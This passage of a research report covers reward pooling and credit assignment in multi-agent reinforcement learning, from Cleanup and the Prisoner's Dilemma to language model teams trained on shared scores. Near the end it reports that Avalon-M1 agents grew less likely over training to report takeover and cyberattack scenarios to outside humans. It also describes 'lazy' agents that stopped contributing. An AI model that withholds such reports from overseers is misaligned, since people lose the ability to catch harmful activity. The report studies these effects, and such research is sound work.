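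A million episodes should also be enough. With five groups, an agent meets each rival group about 200,000 times, so even if it defected in only 1% of those encounters, it would defect 2,000 times. But a deep Q-learner doesn't average all its experience, and a batch of 32 encounters is far too small to reveal the difference.

Finally, noise doesn't favour either action. If it were the whole explanation, some agents would end up cooperating with outsiders and others defecting, but in the follow-up experiment 124 of 125 cooperated.

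Researchers could test for noisy credit by removing from each agent's reward the payoffs of encounters it took no part in. This wouldn't change the agent's incentives, because its choices don't affect those payoffs in the same episode. If agents then learned to defect on outsiders, noise must have been preventing them from learning the advantage of defecting.

### What agents learn from groupmates

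In the follow-up paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that encounters with groupmates give agents a strong signal in favour of cooperation, and that pooling makes rewards less variable. The calculation above casts doubt on whether less variable rewards help agents learn the cost of cooperation. In a group of six with a benefit of 5, pooling cuts the standard deviation of an agent's reward from 2.5 to about 1, but also cuts the effect of the agent's own choice from 1 to 1/6.

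The first part is more promising because all the group labels feed into the same hidden layers, so an adjustment that raises the estimate for cooperating with groupmates can also raise it for cooperating with outsiders. This would push agents towards cooperation more strongly as the benefit b grows. Cooperating with an outsider costs the group c = 1, while cooperating with a groupmate gains it b − c, which is 1 when b is 2, 4 when b is 5, and 9 when b is 10.

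Pairs are again a difficulty. With 15 groups of two, only one encounter in 15 is with a groupmate. When b is 5, cooperating with groupmates gains an average of 4/15 per encounter, before dividing by group size, while cooperating with outsiders loses an average of 14/15. A network that couldn't distinguish the groups at all would therefore learn to defect against everybody. Spillover from groupmates might start cooperation with outsiders in these populations, but something else would have to keep it going.

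Replacing the network with a table would test this explanation. A table has a separate entry for each group, so experience with groupmates couldn't directly change an agent's estimates for outsiders.

### Mutual adjustment between groups

Since all the agents learn at once, each group's rewards depend on what the other groups are learning. Suppose b is 5 and the agents in two groups of six start by acting at random, earning about 2 on average. As cooperation spreads, their average reward approaches 4. An agent that mostly cooperates keeps updating its estimate for cooperation, which rises towards 4. It rarely defects, so its estimate for defection may still be near 2. Cooperation then looks much better to the agent, although it would now earn about 4.17 by defecting on an outsider. Agents in the other group make the same mistake, and their cooperation keeps the first group's rewards high.

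Learning agents can come to cooperate without any groups. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes two Q-learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. But mutual adjustment can't fully explain cooperation in the pooled groups, because agents in groups of one could also adjust to each other, and they defected.

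The explanations may work together. Groupmates could give agents an early tendency to cooperate, noise could slow them in learning that defection earns a higher payoff, and mutual adjustment could then make cooperation look better than it is. This would explain why both grouping and a high benefit matter, but nobody seems to have tested it on these agents.

Mutual adjustment is the easiest of these explanations to isolate. Researchers could let one group learn and replace everyone else with programs that cooperate at a fixed rate. If the group still learned to cooperate with outsiders, its behaviour couldn't depend on the outsiders' learning.

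### Agents with degrees of relatedness

A recent experiment comes close to combining several of these tests. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 agents a different string of six genes, each with two variants. The relatedness of two agents is the share of genes they have in common. After each encounter, an agent receives its own payoff plus the other's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. Pooled groups create incentives similar to a relatedness of 1 between groupmates and 0 between members of different groups.

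The agents cooperated only with opponents whose relatedness exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. If the benefit is five times the cost, for example, this means cooperating with opponents who share at least two of the six genes. When the agents received only their own payoffs, they defected on everybody. Starting with a population of cooperators didn't change the results.

This result qualifies the findings of Radke and colleagues, because it shows that a shared interest with some agents doesn't always lead learners to cooperate with the rest. The reward doesn't dilute the cost of cooperating, and it avoids noise by leaving out encounters between other agents. Each agent's table has a separate entry for every opponent, which prevents spillover. All the agents still learn at once, but in this setting their mutual adjustment alone did not produce cooperation with unrelated opponents.

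Rosseau and colleagues also set the discount factor to 0, so agents maximized only the current reward, while Radke and colleagues set it to 0.99. Since the discount factor affects whether two ungrouped Q-learners cooperate, it might account for some of the difference.

In a second experiment, agents couldn't recognise their opponents and had to treat them all alike, as in the two blind-choice conditions. The agents formed eight communities of eight, each made up of genetically identical agents. Agents cooperated more when they had fewer links to other communities and when the benefit was larger relative to the cost. This agrees with Hamilton's rule, because fewer outside links mean an agent's opponents are more closely related to it on average. But some cooperation appeared even among agents that received only their own payoffs, which the rule does not predict.

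Radke and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could change the reward, the network and the discount factor one at a time. They could start by leaving other agents' encounters out of each agent's reward. If the agents then stopped cooperating with outsiders, noisy credit would be a necessary part of the explanation.

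## Simulations of group size, shared credit and partial sharing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing one of two actions. Members of a working group usually face a harder task, because they must work out which jobs need doing and who should do them. Researchers often study this with Cleanup, a computer game in which agents clean a river so that apples grow for everyone. In several Cleanup experiments, agents that shared rewards with the whole population collected fewer apples than agents that shared with only one or two others.

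### The Cleanup game

Edward Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup in 2018. The map is a grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. At each step an agent can move, turn, fire a cleaning beam or fire a beam that punishes another agent. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning.

In Radke and colleagues' 2022 version, no apples grow while waste covers 40 per cent or more of the river. As waste falls below that level, the chance that an apple appears at a given spot rises steadily, reaching 5 per cent per step when the river is completely clean. Waste keeps coming back, so some agents have to keep cleaning.

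Pooling payoffs strengthens the incentive to clean. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to clean, and the cleaner river yields g extra apples, which all six agents in the population pick in equal shares. A group of m members collects gm/6 of them, so cleaning raises the group's payoff if g is greater than 6/m. This threshold is 6 for a single agent, 3 for a pair, 2 for a group of three and 1 for a group of six. Cleaning raises the total number of apples when g is above 1, which is the same threshold as for the group of six, so one group of six would do best if only incentives mattered.

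### Small groups against one large group

Radke and colleagues trained six agents in four arrangements: one group of six, two groups of three, three groups of two, and six single agents. Each agent saw only part of the map and learned independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that keeps each update small. The researchers ran every arrangement eight times, for 160,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

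The two groups of three and the three pairs both earned more than the group of six. Earlier researchers had thought that sharing rewards across the whole population worked best in Cleanup. The single agents earned little, and in a typical run five of them relied on the sixth to clean.

The difference came from how the agents divided the work. In the group of six, two agents usually picked apples while four cleaned, though in two of the eight runs the split was three and three. The smaller groups usually ended up with four pickers and two cleaners across the whole population. Two cleaners were enough to keep the river clean, so the large group usually had two more than it needed. The best division stayed the same when the researchers changed the waste threshold and the apples' growth rate.

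A group of six would also have earned more with four pickers, and its members would have shared the gain equally. They therefore had no selfish reason to keep cleaning, but had failed to learn the better division.

Radke and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents' rewards were spread, using

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) / (2N² × average reward)

where Rᵢ is agent i's reward after pooling and N is the number of agents. A score of 1 means that everybody receives the same. The group of six always scores 1, because its members share everything. Both sets of smaller groups scored high, and always above the single agents, but the three pairs were less equal than the two groups of three. An example with two cleaners, and four pickers who collect 600 apples each, shows why:

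| Groups | Where the two cleaners are | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six | Anywhere | 1.00 |
| Two groups of three | One in each group | 1.00 |
| Two groups of three | Both in the same group | 0.75 |
| Three pairs | In two different pairs | 0.83 |
| Six single agents | Anywhere | 0.67 |

With three pairs and two cleaners, at least one pair does no cleaning. Its members take home 600 each, while the members of a pair with one cleaner take home 300 each.

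### Why a larger pool can hinder learning

In 2023, Radke and colleagues proposed as an explanation that groupmates make it easier to discover the value of jobs that earn nothing directly, but that too many groupmates hide the effect of each agent's choices.

The paper's main example has two locations. Visiting the first, a switch, earns nothing but makes a reward r available at the second. After agents collect the reward, one must visit the switch again. A single agent receives nothing when it visits the switch. In a group of n, a member who visits the switch immediately receives at least r/n if a groupmate is collecting the reward at the same time, which is more likely in larger groups. The paper's first theorem is that environments with this property exist.

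This advantage is weakened because idle members receive the same r/n. An agent can learn that the switch is useful only if rewards are higher after visiting it than after doing something else.

The second theorem concerns that difference and uses a measure of how much information actions carry about the group's rewards. If the rewards have the same distribution whatever the members do, this information is zero and the members cannot learn from the rewards. Radke and colleagues prove that the information approaches zero as the group grows without limit, because the average of many members' rewards settles near a constant.

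Both effects appear in a simple case where each member independently picks an apple with probability 0.1 at each step:

| Members | Chance that the group earns something | Effect of one member's apple on the pooled payoff | Standard deviation caused by groupmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The effect of a member's own apple is more than three times the noise from its groupmate in a pair, but smaller than the noise in a group of 30. Paying members the total instead of the average would enlarge both columns by the same factor, so it wouldn't help an agent distinguish the effect from the noise. More experience would help, but larger groups need more of it, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their members keep changing their behaviour in the meantime. Language model teams face a similar problem because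 a single reward at the end of a task gives only a weak signal about each of many decisions, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

The theorems don't identify the best group size. Radke and colleagues suggest choosing the largest group in which the information and its variation stay above certain thresholds, but they leave measuring these thresholds to future work.

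### Testing different group sizes

The simplest test, called 4-States, adds two useless locations to the example with the switch. All the agents belong to one group. They use tabular Q-learning and explore at random 30 per cent of the time. One move in ten does not take the agent where it chose to go.

A single agent can earn at most 1/2 per step, by alternating between the switch and the reward. A pair can also average at most 1/2 per member, with one agent staying at the switch while the other collects. Single agents reached 25.2 per cent of this maximum, and pairs reached 66.5 per cent. The pairs' result is close to the best possible, given that about a third of all moves are random. Since the maximum is the same for both, the difference is good evidence that a groupmate helps agents learn.

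Larger groups fell further short of their own maximum. Their members' estimates for the four actions were also more similar, so the members had learned less about which action was best. They visited the switch too often and the reward too rarely, much as the group of six in Cleanup did too much cleaning. Random movement would produce the same pattern, because it puts a quarter of the agents at the switch, although a large group needs only one there.

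In Cleanup, groups of two and four earned the most per member, with half of their agents cleaning and half picking. Groups of three did slightly worse because two members cleaned for a single picker, and reward tended to fall in groups of more than four. Behaviour was least random in pairs and became more random as groups grew. In a group of four, one cleaner worked on the upper river and the other on the lower river. In a group of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch.

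The third environment, Neural MMO, is a large world where agents gather food and water. The researchers rewarded an agent only when the scarcer of its two supplies increased, so it needed both. Single agents never learned to gather both and received no reward. Groups of two, three and four did best, with members specialising in different resources. But groupmates shared their supplies as well as their rewards, so a pair could succeed with one member gathering only food and the other only water. The gain over single agents may therefore come from sharing supplies rather than from a better learning signal.

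The 2023 tests in Cleanup and Neural MMO also confound group size with population size, because the whole population was one group. A larger group meant more agents on the map, and in Cleanup more agents had to share the same orchard. Reward per member could fall for that reason even if every agent learned perfectly. The 2022 experiment always used six agents, so it is better evidence that the size of the pool itself matters.

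### Help that nobody sees

Credit assignment can also fail in a group of two. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a small grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 if both doors are open. To earn this shared reward, the agent that uses the key first must drop it so the other can find it.

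An agent loses nothing by dropping the key once its own door is open. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent has already used it. Malenfant and Richards call this kind of help a "hidden gift".

Agents trained with each of the nine learning methods tested, including several designed for credit assignment in groups, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. With most of the methods designed for groups, agents almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether they were holding the key and whether their door was open did not solve the problem.

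Giving each agent a record of its own last action helped only the simplest policy gradient method. With this record and some memory, an agent can connect the bonus to having dropped the key earlier. The more elaborate methods still failed, including one based on PPO, the method used in Cleanup. The researchers don't fully know why, but suggest that PPO's limit on the size of updates may be part of the reason.

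Even the successful agents varied a great deal from run to run. Malenfant and Richards made them more reliable by adding a correction for how the shared bonus depends on a policy that is still changing. The version of this correction that uses only an agent's own policy produced the least variation. It requires agents to distinguish the individual part of their reward from the shared part, which they cannot do if they receive only a pooled average.

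Pooling payoffs would strengthen the first agent's incentive to drop the key, but the gift would remain hidden. In the original game, the first agent gains 1 if the second opens its door. If the two agents averaged all their payoffs, the first would gain 1.25, because it would also receive half of the second agent's 0.5. It would still have to learn that dropping the key caused the gain.

### Sharing only part of the reward

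Agents can also keep some of their own reward and share the rest. In a second 2023 paper, Radke and colleagues describe an agent's "credo" as three weights that add up to 1:

reward = ψ × own payoff + φ × group's average + ω × population's average

The researchers tested 21 combinations of weights in Cleanup, in steps of 0.2, with six agents in three pairs. They ran each combination eight times, and all six agents had the same weights throughout a run. When all agents have the same weights, sharing moves reward between them but doesn't change the average, so any difference in average reward comes from how the agents behave.

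The table translates some of the combinations into what an apple is worth to an agent, depending on who picks it:

| Weights (own, pair, population) | Apple picked by the agent | Apple picked by its partner | Apple picked by an outsider | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
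| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents that kept a fifth of their own reward and shared the rest with the population earned 33 per cent more than agents that shared everything with the population. Agents that kept a fifth and shared the rest with their partner earned 30 per cent more. The other three of the five best combinations, which included full sharing within pairs, also put a high weight on the pair. Completely selfish agents earned the least.

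In a typical run with full sharing across the population, two pickers collected over 700 apples each. When agents kept a fifth of their rewards and shared the rest, four pickers collected about 600 each. The total rose by 71 per cent, from about 1,400 apples to 2,400. Average reward rose by only 33 per cent, presumably because the averages include runs in which the agents divided the work less well.

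The evidence is strongest for sharing within pairs, because four similar combinations all did well. The combination with a weight of 0.8 on the population was also among the five best, but no similar combination was, so its result may be due more to chance.

Radke and colleagues think that keeping part of the reward makes the effect of an agent's own actions easier to detect. But partial sharing also changes the agent's incentives. Under full sharing too many agents cleaned, and partial sharing gave cleaners a reason to start picking. In a game where full sharing left too few agents cleaning, partial sharing would reduce cleaning further. Results from Cleanup cannot distinguish the two explanations, because more agents would pick under either one.

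### Agents that adjust their own weights

The best weights are hard to know in advance, so in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let agents choose their own. Each agent has one learner that controls its behaviour in the game and another that can change the agent's weights by 0.2 after every 96 episodes, depending on the reward the agent has been earning.

Six agents in three pairs started out sharing everything with the population. By the end they earned an average of 320, which was 21 per cent more than the 264 earned by agents whose weights stayed fixed at full sharing, but slightly less than agents that always shared fully within pairs. The experiment had only four runs per condition and one starting point, and Radke and Tilbury present the results as preliminary.

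In one run, the improvement came from a single agent changing roles. Three agents picked and three cleaned until halfway through, when one cleaner gave more weight to its own and its pair's rewards and then became a picker. That produced the usual best division of four pickers and two cleaners. Since one agent's switch was enough, the earlier division was probably not even a person-by-person optimum.

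The fixed agents with full sharing now settled on three pickers and three cleaners, instead of the two pickers and four cleaners usually seen in the earlier experiments. Radke and Tilbury had switched to a newer version of the software library and trained the agents for twice as long. The new version made the agents learn more gradually even with the same settings, so the exact division of labour seems to depend partly on the software.

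Letting agents choose their own sharing weights also creates a new social dilemma. An agent's weight is the fraction of its reward that it puts into a common pot, and each agent draws from the pot in proportion to its weight. Suppose a picker earns 600 and has a weight of 0.2, while a cleaner earns nothing and has a weight of 1. The pot contains 120, of which the cleaner receives 100 and the picker 20. The picker could keep all 600 by sharing nothing, but the cleaner would then have no reason to clean. In the run the paper describes in detail, one picker leaned towards keeping its own reward, while the cleaner in its pair leaned towards sharing with the population. Sharing did not collapse, but longer training might give pickers time to learn to stop sharing.

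### Joining a pool voluntarily

Agents that belong to different owners may be unwilling to share at all. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods that don't require every agent to take part. The agents pool knowledge about how to act, but each keeps its own payoff.

In the first method, agents send the parameters of their policies to a central "federation". The federation combines them into a policy aimed at the population's average reward and maintains another policy aimed at equal rewards. Each agent then maximises its own reward minus a penalty for moving away from these two policies. In the second method, agents exchange policy parameters or gradients directly with other members of their local federations, without a central federation.

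The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the central method approaches a stable policy to within a fixed error, and that the bound tightens with more participants. It also proves that participants' policies become alike under the second method. Neither result guarantees a Nash equilibrium or a high total reward.

Dong and colleagues compared their methods with more than a dozen others, including independent learners, agents rewarded with the population's average reward, inequality-averse agents, and an earlier version of the federation in which all agents had to take part. In three simple resource-sharing games, the central method earned about as much in total as selfish independent learners, and both earned more than the same learners did when rewarded with the average. The compulsory federation earned the most. The local method came close when all agents took part, and with only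 half taking part it did better than the central method.

In the main comparison, with populations of three and five, both new methods also earned more than the alternatives in Cleanup and in Harvest, a game in which picking too many apples stops them growing back. In one of the simple games, two separate federations did better than several overlapping ones. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching agreement across overlapping federations.

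In the simple games, agents outside the federation earned less than those inside it. But the researchers decided at the start which agents would take part, so the agents never chose whether to join. The comparison also doesn't show what a particular member would lose by leaving. Dong and colleagues list free entry and exit during training as future work.

Pooling payoffs would give successful agents a stronger reason to leave. If four pickers collect 600 apples each and share them with two cleaners, everybody receives 400. A picker who left would receive 600 as long as the others kept working as before, and the remaining five agents would receive 360 each. Members of a federation that pools only knowledge don't have this temptation, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents would voluntarily pool their payoffs.

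### Equal pay and unequal roles

Agents can receive equal rewards while doing very different jobs. In a pursuit game from *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (Grupen, Selman and Lee, 2022), several pursuers chase one evader. The reward is +50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. The pursuers have to work together when they are no faster than the evader.

Pursuers learned sophisticated coordination only when they all shared the reward for a capture. They then settled into fixed roles, with most of them driving the evader towards one teammate, who captured it. The paper measures fairness by how much each agent contributes to the shared reward, and by that measure the outcome was very unequal.

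To prevent this, Grupen and colleagues make the pursuers follow interchangeable policies. If two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions, so an agent's role depends on its position, not its identity. They prove that this makes each agent's expected contribution independent of its identity, provided that the agents have equal abilities and are equally likely to start in any position. Pursuers trained with a softer version, which penalises departures from the rule instead of forbidding them, captured more evaders than those under the strict version. Fairness did not reduce captures when the pursuers were fast, but the slower they were, the more it did, presumably because fixed roles matter more when the task is hard.

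The same distinction affects results in Cleanup. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient of the apples each agent picks. It is 0 if all agents pick the same number and approaches 1 if a single agent in a large population picks them all. If two agents in a group of six pick equal numbers of apples and the other four pick none, the Gini coefficient is 0.67, but the group scores a perfect 1 for equality when Radke and colleagues count rewards after pooling.

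Xu and colleagues replace the sum of the agents' rewards with the sum of their logarithms, an objective called proportional fairness. Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α × (sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents)

where V is an agent's expected long-run reward and α sets how much it cares about the others. An extra apple counts in proportion to 1/V, so it matters ten times as much if it goes to an agent with 10 apples as it does if it goes to one with 100.

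In the experiment, seven agents played Cleanup in episodes of only 100 steps. With α at 1, so that all agents had the same objective, those trained on the logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode, and all seven picked similar numbers. Agents trained on the plain sum collected about 40. Only two of them learned to pick, and the group's Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

The agents trained on the sum did worse even at maximising the sum, so the result reflects a difference in learning, not a tradeoff between fairness and total reward. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the sum receive reward from others whatever they do, which weakens the link between their actions and their reward. Logarithms reduce the influence of agents who already earn a lot. But training lasted only 300,000 steps, about one five-hundredth as long as in the 2022 experiment by Radke and colleagues.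 Longer training or a newer algorithm might narrow the gap.

Partial altruism did better still. With the PPO-based version of the method, the agents collected the most apples when α was 0.7 and the fewest when it was 1. A less stable version did best at 0.5. Similarly, agents in the credo experiments did better when they kept some extra weight on their own reward. In both cases, the learners did best with incentives that differed somewhat from their designers' goal.

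The logarithm also makes the results depend on where the payoff scale starts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning of this report, adding 1 to every payoff makes them all positive, and mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium if α is at least 0.09. If the designer adds 11 instead, α must be at least 0.16. Without the logarithm, the threshold is 0.2 whatever constant the designer adds. In Cleanup, zero apples is a natural starting point, but many tasks don't have one.

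Designers of shared rewards also have to decide how to combine the members' results. *s³* (2026), for example, rewards a team of language models for its best answer, because rewarding the average would encourage each model to solve the problem separately.

### Unequal groups and private types

Most of these results come from populations of two to seven agents, and a large share come from Cleanup. In the experiments on separate pooled groups, Radke and colleagues also gave every group the same number of members to keep the comparison simple.

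Unequal groups could behave differently. By the earlier calculation, if the six agents in Cleanup form a group of four and a pair, cleaning is worthwhile for the larger group when g is above 1.5 and for the pair only when it is above 3. Between those values, the group of four has a reason to clean and the pair has a reason to leave the cleaning to them. An experiment with equal groups wouldn't reveal this kind of free-riding.

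The agents in these studies have no private types that change what outcomes are worth to them. Agents in Cleanup see only part of the map, but an apple is worth 1 to all of them. The pursuers' speeds can differ from the evader's, but each experiment fixes the speeds in advance.

Private types could change who should do which job. Suppose each member of a pair values the apples it picks at either 1 or 3 apiece, with equal probability and independently of the other member. One member must clean so that the other can pick 100 apples. If they know each other's types, the member who values apples more can pick, and the pair earns 250 on average. If each knows only its own type, they can do no better than agree on fixed roles, which earns 200 on average.

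Cleanup could test this if researchers drew a new value for each agent at the start of every episode and either showed it to groupmates or kept it private. Fixed roles, which worked well in the existing experiments, would then handicap groups whose members know each other's values. Over a long episode, agents whose values were private might learn to reveal them through their behaviour, for example by heading for the orchard first.

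## Language model agents trained on a shared reward

An agent in Cleanup chooses from a few moves, but a language model agent can answer with a page of prose or a computer program. The model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are small pieces of text, and draws each one from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities to make high-scoring answers more likely. If several such agents work on one task and learn from a single score for their combined work, they are a pooled group whose members choose separately.

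### How MAGRPO trains a group

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization, or MAGRPO. The "group" in the name is a set of attempts at the same task, not a set of agents. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a task and gives each agent its own prompt. One agent might have to write a helper function and the other the main function that uses it.
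2. Each agent writes several answers. The agents' first answers together make up the first joint attempt, their second answers make up the second, and so on.
3. A scoring program gives each joint attempt one score.
4. The training program subtracts the average score of all the attempts from each score. The result is the attempt's relative score.
5. Each agent's model changes so that its own answers from attempts with positive relative scores become more likely, and those from attempts with negative ones less likely.

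With G attempts and scores R₁ to R_G, the relative score of attempt g is

A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

and agent i follows the slope of

(1/G) Σ A_g × log(probability of agent i's own answer in attempt g)

If a task takes several turns, the score for each turn includes everything the group earns from that turn on. A first draft that earns 1 and leads to a revision that earns 3 therefore scores 4.

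Suppose two agents make four attempts at a coding problem, with an average score of 2:

| Attempt | Helper function | Main function | Score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | correct | faulty | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | faulty | correct | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | faulty | faulty | 1 | −1 |

In attempt 2 the helper agent wrote a correct function, but the update makes that function less likely. Over all four attempts, its correct functions have an average relative score of +0.5 and its faulty ones −0.5, so training favours correct functions overall, though it might not with fewer attempts. If only attempts 2 and 3 had happened, the average score would have been 1.5, and training would have pushed the helper agent towards faulty functions.

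Amato classes MAGRPO as Peshkin and colleagues' policy gradient method for teams, with the average score of the attempts as a baseline. Using the average avoids the need for a second large network to predict scores. Because all the agents share one score, the guarantee for a single pooled group applies in principle. Small steps along exact gradients would converge, though perhaps to a person-by-person optimum. MAGRPO estimates the gradients from a few attempts, so even this convergence is not guaranteed.

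### What the trained groups could do

Liu and colleagues tested language model agents on writing and coding. In one writing task, two small models (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters each) summarised the same online post, one briefly and the other in detail. In the other writing task, each wrote half of a paper's introduction from its abstract. Neither model had access to the other's text. The score combined the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of linking words.

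The pairs trained with MAGRPO reached 94.5 per cent of the maximum score on summaries and 93.1 per cent on introductions. The best untrained alternatives, which included a single larger model and pairs that could read each other's drafts, reached 36.7 and 87.7 per cent. This is weak evidence about cooperation, because only the MAGRPO pairs had trained on the score, and the score doesn't measure whether a summary is accurate.

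The coding test is more informative because it includes a single model that also had training. Two agents with 3 billion parameters each wrote a helper function and a main function without communicating. The score rewarded them in order for defining both functions, using valid syntax, passing tests, and having the main function make proper use of the helper. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems, and CoopHumanEval is a set that the researchers assembled from problems that divide naturally into two parts. The table gives the percentage of tests passed:

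| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model, untrained | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained agents, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two untrained agents, one after the other | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Two untrained agents, after one round of discussion | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| Two MAGRPO agents, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two MAGRPO agents, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

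With one turn, the trained pair did worse than the trained single model on ordinary problems but better on problems suited to two agents. The pair with several turns did best on both, but it also received error reports between turns. No pair was trained on individual rewards, so these comparisons don't show what a shared reward adds.

The agents found several ways to divide the work. Sometimes the main agent split up the problem and relied on the helper for one part. More often it was cautious and wrote a backup for the helper's code or added finishing touches. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, reported that agents trained with MAGRPO called the helper at a rate of 12.5 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for agents trained on preferences between answers.

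### Shared and individual rewards compared

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the MAGRPO experiments. In one task, each of four agents holds a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in order. The numbers act like types because they determine which answer earns the reward. Agents can send messages at any time and have no assigned roles.

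A successful team earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty of up to 0.25 that grows with the share of its token allowance it uses, so a team that uses half earns 0.875. A failed team earns 0. Training compares each team's reward with those of other teams attempting the same problem, much as in MAGRPO, and gives the same relative score to every token that any member wrote.

Teams trained this way learned to coordinate, whereas agents that had the same messaging tools but were rewarded only for their own success did not. Jha and colleagues describe the second case as a social dilemma. A message uses the sender's tokens but benefits the reader, so sharing the reward gives the sender a reason to write it.

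The task gets harder as the team grows, because one agent has to collect everybody's number. If each number reaches that agent with probability 0.9, it learns all of them 73 per cent of the time in a team of four but only 21 per cent in a team of 16. But teams trained with four agents still worked with eight agents, and solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. In a second task, searching a maze, communication cut repeated work by nearly half, and the success rate was up to 9.4 percentage points higher than for the same number of agents searching alone. The models were very small, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

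Rewarding agents for the team's result does not always make the team succeed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varied the weight of a team reward against each agent's local reward, much like the "credo" weights in Cleanup. Claude Opus 4.8 sought out information for the team in 33 per cent of cases when the team reward had a weight of 0.3, and in 89 per cent at 0.4. Fable's rate rose by 64 percentage points from zero to full weight, but its teams did not succeed at any weight, partly because the agents seldom passed the information on.

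A single shared score can also train larger organisations. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a "CEO" agent that hires up to eight specialists, who coordinate through a message board. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model and learn from one relative score, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. After training, the organisation scored 39.0 per cent on a set of hard mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent for the same model working alone. It beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

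Much of that gain came from using more tokens. A single agent given the same total number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the gain, though the organisation finished roughly three times faster. Organisations did not help with coding. The experiment shows that training can succeed without individual credit, but it does not rule out that individual credit would have helped.

In three safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. As training went on, however, they became less likely to report the problem to humans outside the organisation in two of the tests, a takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the shared reward gave no credit for such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

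### Lazy agents

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that one agent in a pair can almost stop contributing. It studied ReMA, in which a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a maths problem and the final result sets the score for every turn. After training, the reasoning agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had said.

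To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers hid one turn from the model and checked how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, dropped from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. An instruction not to give trivial answers raised accuracy only to 75.6 per cent.

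This isn't free-riding. Like the extra cleaners in Cleanup, the lazy agent shares its partner's reward and gains nothing by contributing less.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the credit for an attempt by its number of turns. Suppose two successful attempts have the same relative score, but one takes two turns and the other six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short attempt's turns three times as strongly. Attempts with a lazy agent tended to be short early in training.

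The argument works for successes but not for failures. According to the paper, short failures also receive a smaller penalty, but dividing by fewer turns makes the penalty on each turn larger. The experiments partly support the diagnosis. Removing the division did not eliminate laziness by itself, but when the researchers put it back into their improved system, accuracy fell on all four benchmarks they checked, including from 62.5 to 55.0 per cent on one.

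Their full remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and gives each turn its own score:

score for a turn = shared relative score + α × influence on the next turn + β × restart score

The restart score rewards the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that makes a correct answer more likely. Average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks was:

| | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
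|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Pair, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Pair, trained on the shared score (ReMA) | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Pair, trained with Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Without the remedy, the trained pair did worse than one trained agent. However, the influence term can reward a misleading turn as much as a helpful one, because it measures only how strongly a turn affects the next one.

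### Finer credit

A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened without an agent's contribution. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, do this for a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone and gives the Thinker the difference:

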